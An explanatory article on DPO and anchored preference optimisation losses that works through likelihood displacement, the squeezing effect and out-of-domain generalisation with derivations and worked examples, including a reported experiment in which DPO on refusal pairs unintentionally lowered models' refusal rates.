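# Offline preference optimisation losses: how they anchor chosen and rejected responses, and how the trained models perform outside their training data

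## Preference pairs, the reference model and the DPO loss

Offline preference optimisation methods fine-tune a language model on a fixed set of comparisons. Each comparison contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model preferred. The best-known method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback. DPO trains the model to favour the preferred response over the other more strongly than it did before training. Many later losses also specify whether each response should individually become more or less likely.

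A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. These products are tiny, so papers use their logarithms. A response of a few dozen tokens, for example, may have a log-probability of −50. Papers call the model being trained the "policy" and treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

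### From demonstrations to pairs

Pretraining produces a model that continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a large pretrained Llama model prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name and then continues with scraps of web text. Developers usually address this first with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which they collect good responses to many prompts and raise the log-probability of each one, token by token. SFT does not show the model which responses to avoid.

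Preference pairs supply that negative example. A pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winning" and "losing"). One reason for using pairs is that people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an expert one. The labels don't have to come from people. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues had a small model write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews, scored them with a sentiment classifier, and made six pairs from each set of four. In another, they used 170,000 dialogues in which a human had marked the better of two final replies.

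The label in a pair is relative. It records that one response beat the other, and both may be poor.

DPO also needs a reference model against which to measure changes in likelihood, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model from which preference training starts. Public datasets often contain responses from an unreleased model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their own model on the chosen responses and use the result as the reference, to reduce its mismatch with the data.

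### Offline and online training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same kind of pairs less directly. Developers first train a reward model, a network that gives each response a numerical score, to score chosen responses above rejected ones. The policy then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. One such algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), clips the ratio between a response's new and old probability, which removes the incentive for large changes in any one step. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. It therefore doesn't need a critic, a second network that is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical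 Report* (2024).

RLHF in this form is online, meaning that the current policy generates the training responses. Offline training uses responses collected beforehand. Responses are on-policy if they come from the model being trained and off-policy if they come from anywhere else, so an offline dataset can start out on-policy and become less so as the policy changes.

The DPO loss can be used offline or online. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) vary $s$, the number of training steps between refreshes of the model that writes the responses. Online training has $s = 1$, offline training never refreshes the model, and values such as 10 or 100 are "semi-online". They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on user prompts, using the same reward model to rank responses throughout, and measured win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended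 instructions. The win rate was 27.3% before training, 53.2% after offline DPO, 83.1% after online DPO and 75.2% after GRPO. The differences were smaller on the Math500 problems, where the model scored 47.4% before training, 53.7% after offline DPO and 58.9% after DPO with a refresh every 100 steps, so most of the benefit did not require fully online training.

It is not obvious why fresh samples should help, because they add no new human judgements. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, point out that the reward model in RLHF learns from the same pairs that an offline method would use. They still found that online training performed better on four datasets when they compared policies that had moved equally far from the SFT model. Iterative DPO repeats the cycle of sampling and training, and Zhang (2026), in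 *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, attributes much of its advantage to the explicit preference model it introduces.

*CroCo* (2026), a paper on preference tuning across languages, reports a counterexample in which offline DPO rose about 0.6 above the baseline within 200 steps and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of the baseline. The paper attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit the biases of an external reward model. That may be right for this experiment, but Lanchantin and colleagues also used an external reward model and saw the opposite result, so the use of an external model can't be the explanation by itself. How accurately the reward model scores the policy's own responses probably matters more.

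Developers still use offline training because it takes little compute and is stable. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the models trained with DPO, and says the method can produce a solid model but not the best one.

### Deriving the loss

DPO begins with the objective of RLHF. Suppose that a reward function $r(x,y)$ scores every response. The aim is a policy $\pi$ that earns a high average reward without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

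$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, and the constant $\beta$ sets its strength. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log\left(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and positive otherwise. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it helps prevent the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

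*The best policy.* Since the KL term is itself an average over the policy's responses, it fits inside the first expectation. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimising the average of

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Together the two subtracted terms are the logarithm of $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. Its values don't sum to one over all responses, so the derivation divides them by their total, $Z(x)$. The quantity to minimise is then a KL divergence between $\pi$ and this normalised distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, which gives the optimum:

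$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

One extra unit of reward multiplies a response's odds against another response by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 for $\beta = 1$, 7.4 for $\beta = 0.5$ and 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$.

*The reward as a log-ratio.* Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues solve the equation for the reward instead:

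$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model, devised by statisticians in 1952 for paired comparisons, gives the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as $\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when the reward for $y_w$ is one unit higher. Both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which cannot be computed in practice, but it cancels because the model uses only the difference between them.

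What remains is a probability for each label in the data that depends only on the policy and the reference model. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^{*}$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big),\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

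Training minimises its average over the dataset. There is no reward model to fit and no text to generate along the way.

### Implicit reward, margin and one loss value

The two terms inside the loss are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. A response's implicit reward is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. This reward starts at zero, because the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and becomes positive when the response gains probability. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's.

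This example uses $\beta = 0.1$, the default of Rafailov and colleagues (they used 0.5 for summarisation). The reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −48. Before training, both implicit rewards are zero, so the margin is zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some training, the policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −45 and the rejected one −58. The implicit rewards are now $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$ and $0.1 \times (-10) = -1.0$, so the margin is 1.5. Since $\sigma(1.5) = 0.818$, the loss falls to $-\log 0.818 = 0.201$.

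Other movements lead to exactly the same loss:

| What happened | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Implicit rewards | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen rose, rejected fell | −50 to −45 | −48 to −58 | 0.5 and −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| Both rose | −50 to −30 | −48 to −43 | 2.0 and 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| Both fell | −50 to −55 | −48 to −68 | −0.5 and −2.0 | 1.5 | 0.201 |

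The DPO loss has no explicit KL penalty, but $\beta$ still determines how far the log-probabilities must move to reach a given margin. To reach the example's margin of 1.5, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to change by 15 with $\beta = 0.1$, but only by 3 with $\beta = 0.5$. The gradient of the loss carries a weight of $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which falls as the margin grows, from 0.5 at the start to 0.18 at a margin of 1.5. With a higher $\beta$, the weight therefore falls after a smaller change in the log-probabilities, which leaves the policy closer to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues report that a naive version without this weight can make the model degenerate.

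### What an anchor adds

DPO's loss is the same for every row of that table, yet the three policies may behave very differently, and in practice the chosen response can lose probability. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, illustrate the problem with a dataset whose chosen responses tend to merit 8 out of 10 and whose rejected ones merit 6. A model that already writes answers worth 9 may get worse if training makes the chosen responses more likely, whereas a weaker model would improve. An anchor is a value that a loss compares with the implicit reward of a single response, either in addition to using the margin or instead of it. The simplest anchor is zero, the implicit reward of a response whose probability has not changed. A loss with that anchor can favour either a rise or a fall in the chosen response's probability,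 so its value can differ between the rows. To choose between the two, the designer needs to know how good the responses are compared with the model's own.

### Three meanings of "out of domain"

Papers on these losses often report results "out of domain" or "out of distribution", and they mean different things by it.

*Domain transfer* keeps the task and changes the source of the prompts. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts (the source domain) and then tested them on news articles (the target domain). DPO's summaries beat the human-written ones about 61% of the time on Reddit and 36% on news, while PPO's did so 57% and 26% of the time. The difference between the two scores is the generalisation gap, which was 25 points for DPO and 31 for PPO. Part of any such gap can come from the base model and the reference summaries used for comparison, rather than from a failure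 of transfer. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) used the same two domains and found a gap of 29 points for a pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with no preference training, but under 3 for a pretrained OLMo-3-7B.

In *task transfer*, the model is tested on a different task from the one it was trained on. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained on pairs for 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a broad collection of instructions, and reported accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a separate benchmark. Many researchers evaluate models this way, often without describing the result as out of domain. Training prompts that span many subjects may overlap with the benchmark's, so it is hard to say how much the test data differ from the training data.

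*Uncovered responses* are responses that the training pairs do not contain or resemble, and they can occur even on a training prompt. The KL penalty in the original objective is an average over everything the policy might write, but the DPO loss evaluates only the two responses in each pair. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the pair loses must go to other responses, and the loss has no term that controls which ones. Tang and colleagues tested whether online training outperforms offline training because its samples cover more responses, and found that coverage alone could not convincingly explain the gap. Offline training did improve when they generated the dataset from a distribution close to the starting policy.

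## Why DPO can make the chosen response less likely

In many DPO runs, the chosen response loses probability along with the rejected one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report this. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). They define it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The log-probability of the rejected responses falls further, so the margin still grows.

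### The gradient of the loss

Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in small steps against the gradient of the loss. For one pair with margin $m$, that gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The gradient of a response's log-probability is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest. Each training step moves the parameters along the chosen response's gradient and against the rejected response's gradient, weighting both by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. For a given $\beta$, this weight depends only on the margin $m$, not on whether the chosen response has become more or less likely since training began.

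Take $\beta = 0.1$ and three models whose implicit rewards for the same pair differ:

| Rewards (chosen, rejected) | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Margin | Loss | Weight on the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | +10 | −10 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.012 |
| 3, 1 | +30 | +10 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.012 |
| −1, −3 | −10 | −30 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.012 |

As in the earlier example, the loss and the weight on the next step are the same in every row, even though the chosen response in the last row is about 22,000 times less likely than under the reference model. DPO therefore has no mechanism that reacts to this drop in likelihood.

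### How the two gradients interact

The gradient does contain an upward push on the chosen response, so it is still puzzling that the response can fall. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, attribute this to what they call gradient entanglement. The same parameters produce both responses, so a step that lowers one usually affects the other. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small step, the log-probabilities have changed by approximately

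$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx C\left(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\right)$$

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\approx C\left(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\right)$$

Here $C$ is a positive constant, $\|g\|^2$ is the squared length of a gradient, and the inner product $g_w\cdot g_l$ is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. Subtracting the second line from the first gives $C\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. To this approximation, then, a step never shrinks the margin. The separate changes can have either sign, as these invented values with $C = 1$ show:

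| $\|g_w\|^2$ | $\|g_l\|^2$ | $g_w\cdot g_l$ | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 3 | +1 | −6 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |

The chosen response becomes less likely when the inner product of the two responses' gradients exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. Since an inner product can't be larger than the product of the two lengths, this can happen only if the rejected response has the longer gradient. Yuan and colleagues report that when they trained Mistral 7B with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, the log-probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses tended to fall.

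The inner product tends to be large when the responses share much of their wording. Yuan and colleagues analyse two responses that differ by one word in the middle. To a first approximation, the shared words before the difference stay equally likely, the chosen response's differing word becomes more likely, and the shared words after it become less likely.

Those later words can lose probability even though they also appear in the chosen response, because DPO raises them in the context of the chosen response and lowers them in the almost identical context of the rejected one. Suppose the model gives the next shared word a probability of 0.9 after the chosen beginning and 0.8 after the rejected beginning. The push on a word's score is proportional to one minus its probability, so the downward push is twice the upward push (0.2 against 0.1). If everything the model learns in one context carries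 over to the other, the word's score falls in both. This result requires the shared words to be more likely after the chosen beginning, which Yuan and colleagues assume. When the shared ending is longer, more words lose probability.

They checked this by training GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen response became more likely when the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative". It became less likely when both labels were followed by the word "sentiment", and its probability fell further when both were followed by "sentiment based on my judgement".

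### Is the loss itself lopsided?

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, look for the cause in the loss function. They write it in terms of two ratios, $x_w$ and $x_l$, which are the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under the policy divided by their probabilities under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\frac{x_w^{\beta}}{x_w^{\beta}+x_l^{\beta}},\qquad \left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x_w}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x_l}\right|=\frac{x_l}{x_w}$$

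Once training has made the chosen ratio $x_w$ larger than the rejected ratio $x_l$, the loss is more sensitive to a small change in $x_l$ than to an equal change in $x_w$. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO makes rejected responses less likely faster than it makes chosen ones more likely.

This asymmetry comes from measuring changes in probability instead of log-probability. Training changes parameters, and a parameter change that multiplies both ratios by the same factor moves the larger one by more in absolute terms. That effect cancels $x_l/x_w$ exactly and leaves the equal weights in the DPO gradient. With a margin of 2 and $\beta = 0.1$, $x_l/x_w$ is $e^{-20}$, or about two in a billion, so without the cancellation the chosen response would receive almost no upward push. Feng and colleagues ran no experiments to test their account. Their formula describes the loss correctly, but it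 can't explain the fall in the chosen response's probability without something like Yuan and colleagues' interaction between gradients.

### The squeezing effect

Another asymmetry comes from the way language models compute probabilities. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed that when training pushes one token down, its logit falls in proportion to one minus its probability. The logits of the other tokens rise in proportion to their own probabilities, so the most likely of them rises most. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

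Suppose that four tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and that a large step pushes down the last one. With a step size of 1, the logits change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.09 and −0.99, and the new probabilities are about 80%, 14%, 6% and 0.2%. The last token's probability falls by less than one percentage point, but the first token's rises by about ten. Most of that increase comes from the second and third tokens, which the update did not target.

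Ren and Sutherland prove that, in a simple classifier with fixed input features, a training step that penalises one token always lowers that token's probability and raises that of the most likely other token. The effect on the remaining tokens depends on the starting distribution. If all tokens start out equally likely, the unpenalised tokens share the gain equally. If the distribution is strongly peaked, as it usually is in a pretrained language model, the most likely of the unpenalised tokens tends to gain probability while all the others lose it. The effect on the other tokens is also more severe when the penalised token was already unlikely.

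DPO pushes the chosen response up while pushing the rejected one down, which makes squeezing harder to analyse. At the first token where the two responses differ, the model has read the same text for both, so the upward and downward pushes cancel for every token except the two in the pair. Squeezing can begin only after that token, when the contexts differ. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this and leave the full interaction between the two pushes to later work.

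Squeezing is more likely with off-policy data, because a response written by a person or another model is often unlikely under the policy. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ only partly prevents squeezing, because it starts at 0.5 even for a rejected response that the model would almost never write, and it is still 0.12 at a margin of 2. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, similarly traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses for which the loss is already small but the gradient is still too large.

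Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs to see where the probability went in practice. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of several kinds of response, including paraphrases of the chosen and rejected responses and answers to unrelated questions. All of these became less likely as DPO continued. Paraphrases of the chosen response lost probability faster than the chosen response itself, and paraphrases of the rejected response lost it faster still.

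Ren and Sutherland then recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position in each chosen response. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. The most likely tokens need not form a good response, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability on them explains why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

Their account predicts that squeezing should weaken if the rejected responses are more likely before DPO starts. They tested this by including the rejected responses in supervised fine-tuning. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with a normally trained one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. Other responses also lost probability more slowly, as predicted.

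*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to GRPO and proposes a score for finding harmful tokens before the model updates on them.

### Displacement with single-token responses

Shared endings and diverging contexts can't be the only causes, because Razin and colleagues found that the chosen response also became less likely when each response was a single token. They asked the model whether it agreed with a given statement. After a short round of SFT on the chosen tokens, they applied DPO to one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

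| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "no"; several forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; "yes" and "Yeah" |
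| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The largest fall in the table is harmless because Llama still agreed with the statement and only changed the capitalisation or spacing of its "yes". Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. For example, displacement is catastrophic when training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" makes it more likely to answer "Yes".

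DPO can make the chosen response less likely because of how the model represents tokens. The model represents the prompt as a vector called the hidden embedding, and each token in its vocabulary has its own vector, called an unembedding. A token's logit is the inner product of its unembedding and the hidden embedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of any token whose unembedding points that way, whether or not its meaning is close to that of the chosen token.

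In a simplified example, unembeddings have one dimension, running from denial to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +2. If "No" is the chosen response and "Never" the rejected one, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction from "Never" to "No", which is +1, towards agreement. Moving one unit in this direction lowers the logit of "Never" by 2 and that of "No" by 1, which widens the margin between them as intended, but it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 2.

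Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, prove that the chosen response must become more likely when both responses are single tokens. But they hold the hidden embeddings fixed and let training change only the last layer, which rules out the movement in this example. Training a real model changes both. The probability of a single-token chosen response can therefore fall, although it rose in the GPT-2 experiment with "Positive" and "Negative".

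Razin and colleagues found similar falls in the chosen response's likelihood when they skipped the initial SFT and when they used IPO, another loss that depends on the margin.

### A score that predicts displacement

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity from the model's hidden embeddings. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score of the pair is

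$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's likelihood. The score has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for that fall, but uses summed hidden embeddings instead of gradients. It simplifies the exact analysis, which gives each pair of positions its own coefficient, by setting every coefficient to one. Scoring every pair of responses takes only one pass of the model over the dataset, without any training.

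To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, then selected groups of 512 around the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They trained a model on each group separately and measured the change in the likelihood of the chosen responses. For all the models, the change became less favourable as the group's score increased, from a rise in likelihood in the lowest group to a severe fall in the highest. They found a similar pattern on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

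Two simpler measures failed: edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and a comparison of only the final hidden embeddings of the two responses. Edit distance's failure seems to conflict with the finding that shared wording drives the fall. This is probably because Yuan and colleagues built pairs that differed by one word, whereas most pairs in a general dataset share little wording, and how similarly the model represents them depends on other things.

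The score depends partly on response length. The hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always had a positive inner product, so a long rejected response adds many positive terms to the score. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the chosen one.

### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two responses to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. The researchers preferred refusals to other responses, and used a reward model to choose when both responses had the same label. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the prompts had two refusals.

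DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The chosen refusals lost probability to answers that complied. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the result.

Like "No" and "Never", two refusals differ in ways that have little to do with refusing, and training the model to prefer one over the other can make both less likely. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have higher length-adjusted CHES scores than pairs with one of each. The refusal rate fell when they trained on only the pairs with two refusals, and also when they trained on only the pairs with two compliant answers.

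The models had generated these responses themselves, so the data were on-policy when training began. Ren and Sutherland expect on-policy data to reduce squeezing, because the rejected responses are then not especially unlikely. They may be right, but on-policy data did not prevent displacement here.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusals above their initial level. Adding a supervised term for the chosen response to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. Results were similar when Razin and colleagues kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusals fell again when they kept more. They did not test whether filtering helps with general instruction following. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and pairs that cause displacement. Its method, MixDPO, orders training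 examples by difficulty (curriculum learning). With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, MixDPO outperformed two losses that add a term to protect the chosen response.

### When a fall is expected and when it is harmful

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that the chosen responses should lose probability in the usual training pipeline. If one samples responses from the reference model and averages their implicit rewards, the result is

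$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\right)$$

The average reward of responses sampled from the reference model must fall below zero as soon as training makes the trained model differ from it. Developers often create the reference model by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen responses. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average reward should fall too. In an experiment with the Pythia 2.8B model on Reddit summaries, the rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell when SFT came first, but the chosen responses' rewards stayed above zero without SFT.

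The equation constrains only an average, so a particular response can still become more likely. Suppose that the reference model gives two responses a probability of 50% each, and training raises the better one to 90% and lowers the other to 10%. The average log-ratio is then −0.51, even though the better response has become more likely. The argument therefore works only to the extent that the chosen responses represent what the reference model writes. Continued SFT on the chosen responses would also satisfy the equation while making those responses more likely. The argument also cannot explain every case, because Razin and colleagues observed chosen responses becoming less likely without SFT.

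Still, more SFT seems to make the fall steeper. Ren and Sutherland compared models with zero, one and ten passes of SFT before DPO, and probabilities fell fastest after ten. They think this is because long fine-tuning makes the distribution more peaked, which strengthens squeezing. Rafailov and Hejna's group also thought the fall they had predicted could cause overfitting, because DPO lowers the likelihood of all the training data in favour of responses outside it.

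A drop in the probability of one long response does little direct damage. A response with a log-probability of −50 has a probability of about $2\times10^{-22}$, so the model would almost never have produced those exact words. The effect depends on whether similar responses also lose probability and which responses replace them. If the replacements are paraphrases or better answers, the drop is harmless. It may even be the right outcome when the model already writes better responses than the dataset contains, the case D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed APO-down for. Razin and colleagues infer from DPO's success on general benchmarks that displacement is often benign in ordinary instruction following.

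The risk is greater when few alternatives are acceptable. Most responses to a mathematical problem are wrong, so probability taken from a correct solution can easily go to an incorrect one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point and cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning. Yuan and colleagues add cases where the chosen responses come from a much stronger model or from careful human demonstrations. In these cases, the developer wants the model to reproduce the chosen responses, so making them less likely works against the purpose of training.

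Removing the downward push on rejected responses would avoid squeezing, but it might also make the model generalise less well. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the part of DPO that makes the chosen response more likely from the part that makes the rejected one less likely. The downward push had no clear effect on the final outcome on in-distribution data, but it did affect the outcome on out-of-distribution data later in training. The paper suggests that this may be part of why DPO generalises better than SFT.

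## APO-zero and APO-down: two losses for two relations between model and data

The DPO loss does not account for how the chosen responses compare with the model's own answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore proposed anchored preference optimisation (APO), a family of losses that also let the developer choose whether each response should become more or less likely. They define the family as any loss that favours a higher reward for the chosen response than for the rejected one and also constrains at least one of the two rewards individually. Of the two losses they tested, APO-zero is meant for models whose own answers are worse than the chosen responses, and APO-down for models whose answers are better.

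### How correct labels can make a model worse

Every label is correct in the earlier example, where a model whose responses are typically worth 9 trains on chosen responses worth 8 and rejected ones worth 6. But if training makes the chosen responses and others like them more likely, it must make other responses less likely, and most of what this model writes is better than an 8. This situation is common in practice. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and about 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from models ranked below it on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking built from human votes.

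A strong model can still learn from a pair when both responses are worse than its own, as Contextual AI, where most of the authors worked, points out in its summary of the research. Whatever makes a response scored 8 better than one scored 6, such as fewer factual errors, may also improve one scored 9. Training can teach the model this by lowering the probability of both responses, with a larger drop for the rejected one.

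The argument assumes that training on one response changes the probability of similar ones. Raising or lowering the probability of one long response does little harm by itself. Raising it does harm if the model also learns the general quality of the chosen responses, such as their shallower explanations. If the model learned only what separates an 8 from a 6, it would matter much less whether the chosen response's probability rose or fell. Experiments are needed to find out which of these happens.

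Contextual AI distinguishes three relations between a model and a pair. With the same scores of 8 and 6, they look like this:

| Quality of the model's own answers | Chosen response (8) | Rejected response (6) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Less likely | Less likely, by more | APO-down |
| 7 | More likely | Less likely | APO-zero |
| 4 | More likely, by more | More likely | Neither |

If a model's responses usually score 4, even the rejected response would be an improvement. APO-zero fits this case better than APO-down because it raises the likelihood of the chosen response, but it also lowers the likelihood of the rejected one.

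### The two losses

Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, and $m=r_w-r_l$ for the margin. The losses for one pair are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

APO-zero has a separate term for each response and no term for the margin between their rewards. Its loss falls when the chosen reward rises or the rejected reward falls. In APO-down, the first term falls when the chosen response becomes less likely, and the second falls when the margin grows.

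The APO losses tell apart the three models from the previous section, which have the same margin and the same DPO loss:

| Rewards (chosen, rejected) | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1 | 0.127 | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3, 1 | 0.127 | −0.22 | 0.07 |
| −1, −3 | 0.127 | −0.22 | −0.61 |

APO-zero is lowest when the chosen response has gained probability and the rejected one has lost it. It gives the other two models the same loss, because it penalises a rise in both probabilities as much as an equal fall in both. APO-down is lowest when both probabilities have fallen. It is highest in the second row, where the chosen response has become $e^{30}$ times as likely as under the reference model (with $\beta=0.1$).

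### What each loss does to each response

The derivatives show how each loss changes the two rewards during training. They contain the slope of the sigmoid, $\delta(z)=\sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z))$, which is 0.25 at $z=0$ and falls towards zero on both sides.

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}}{\partial r_w}=-\delta(r_w),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}}{\partial r_l}=\delta(r_l)$$

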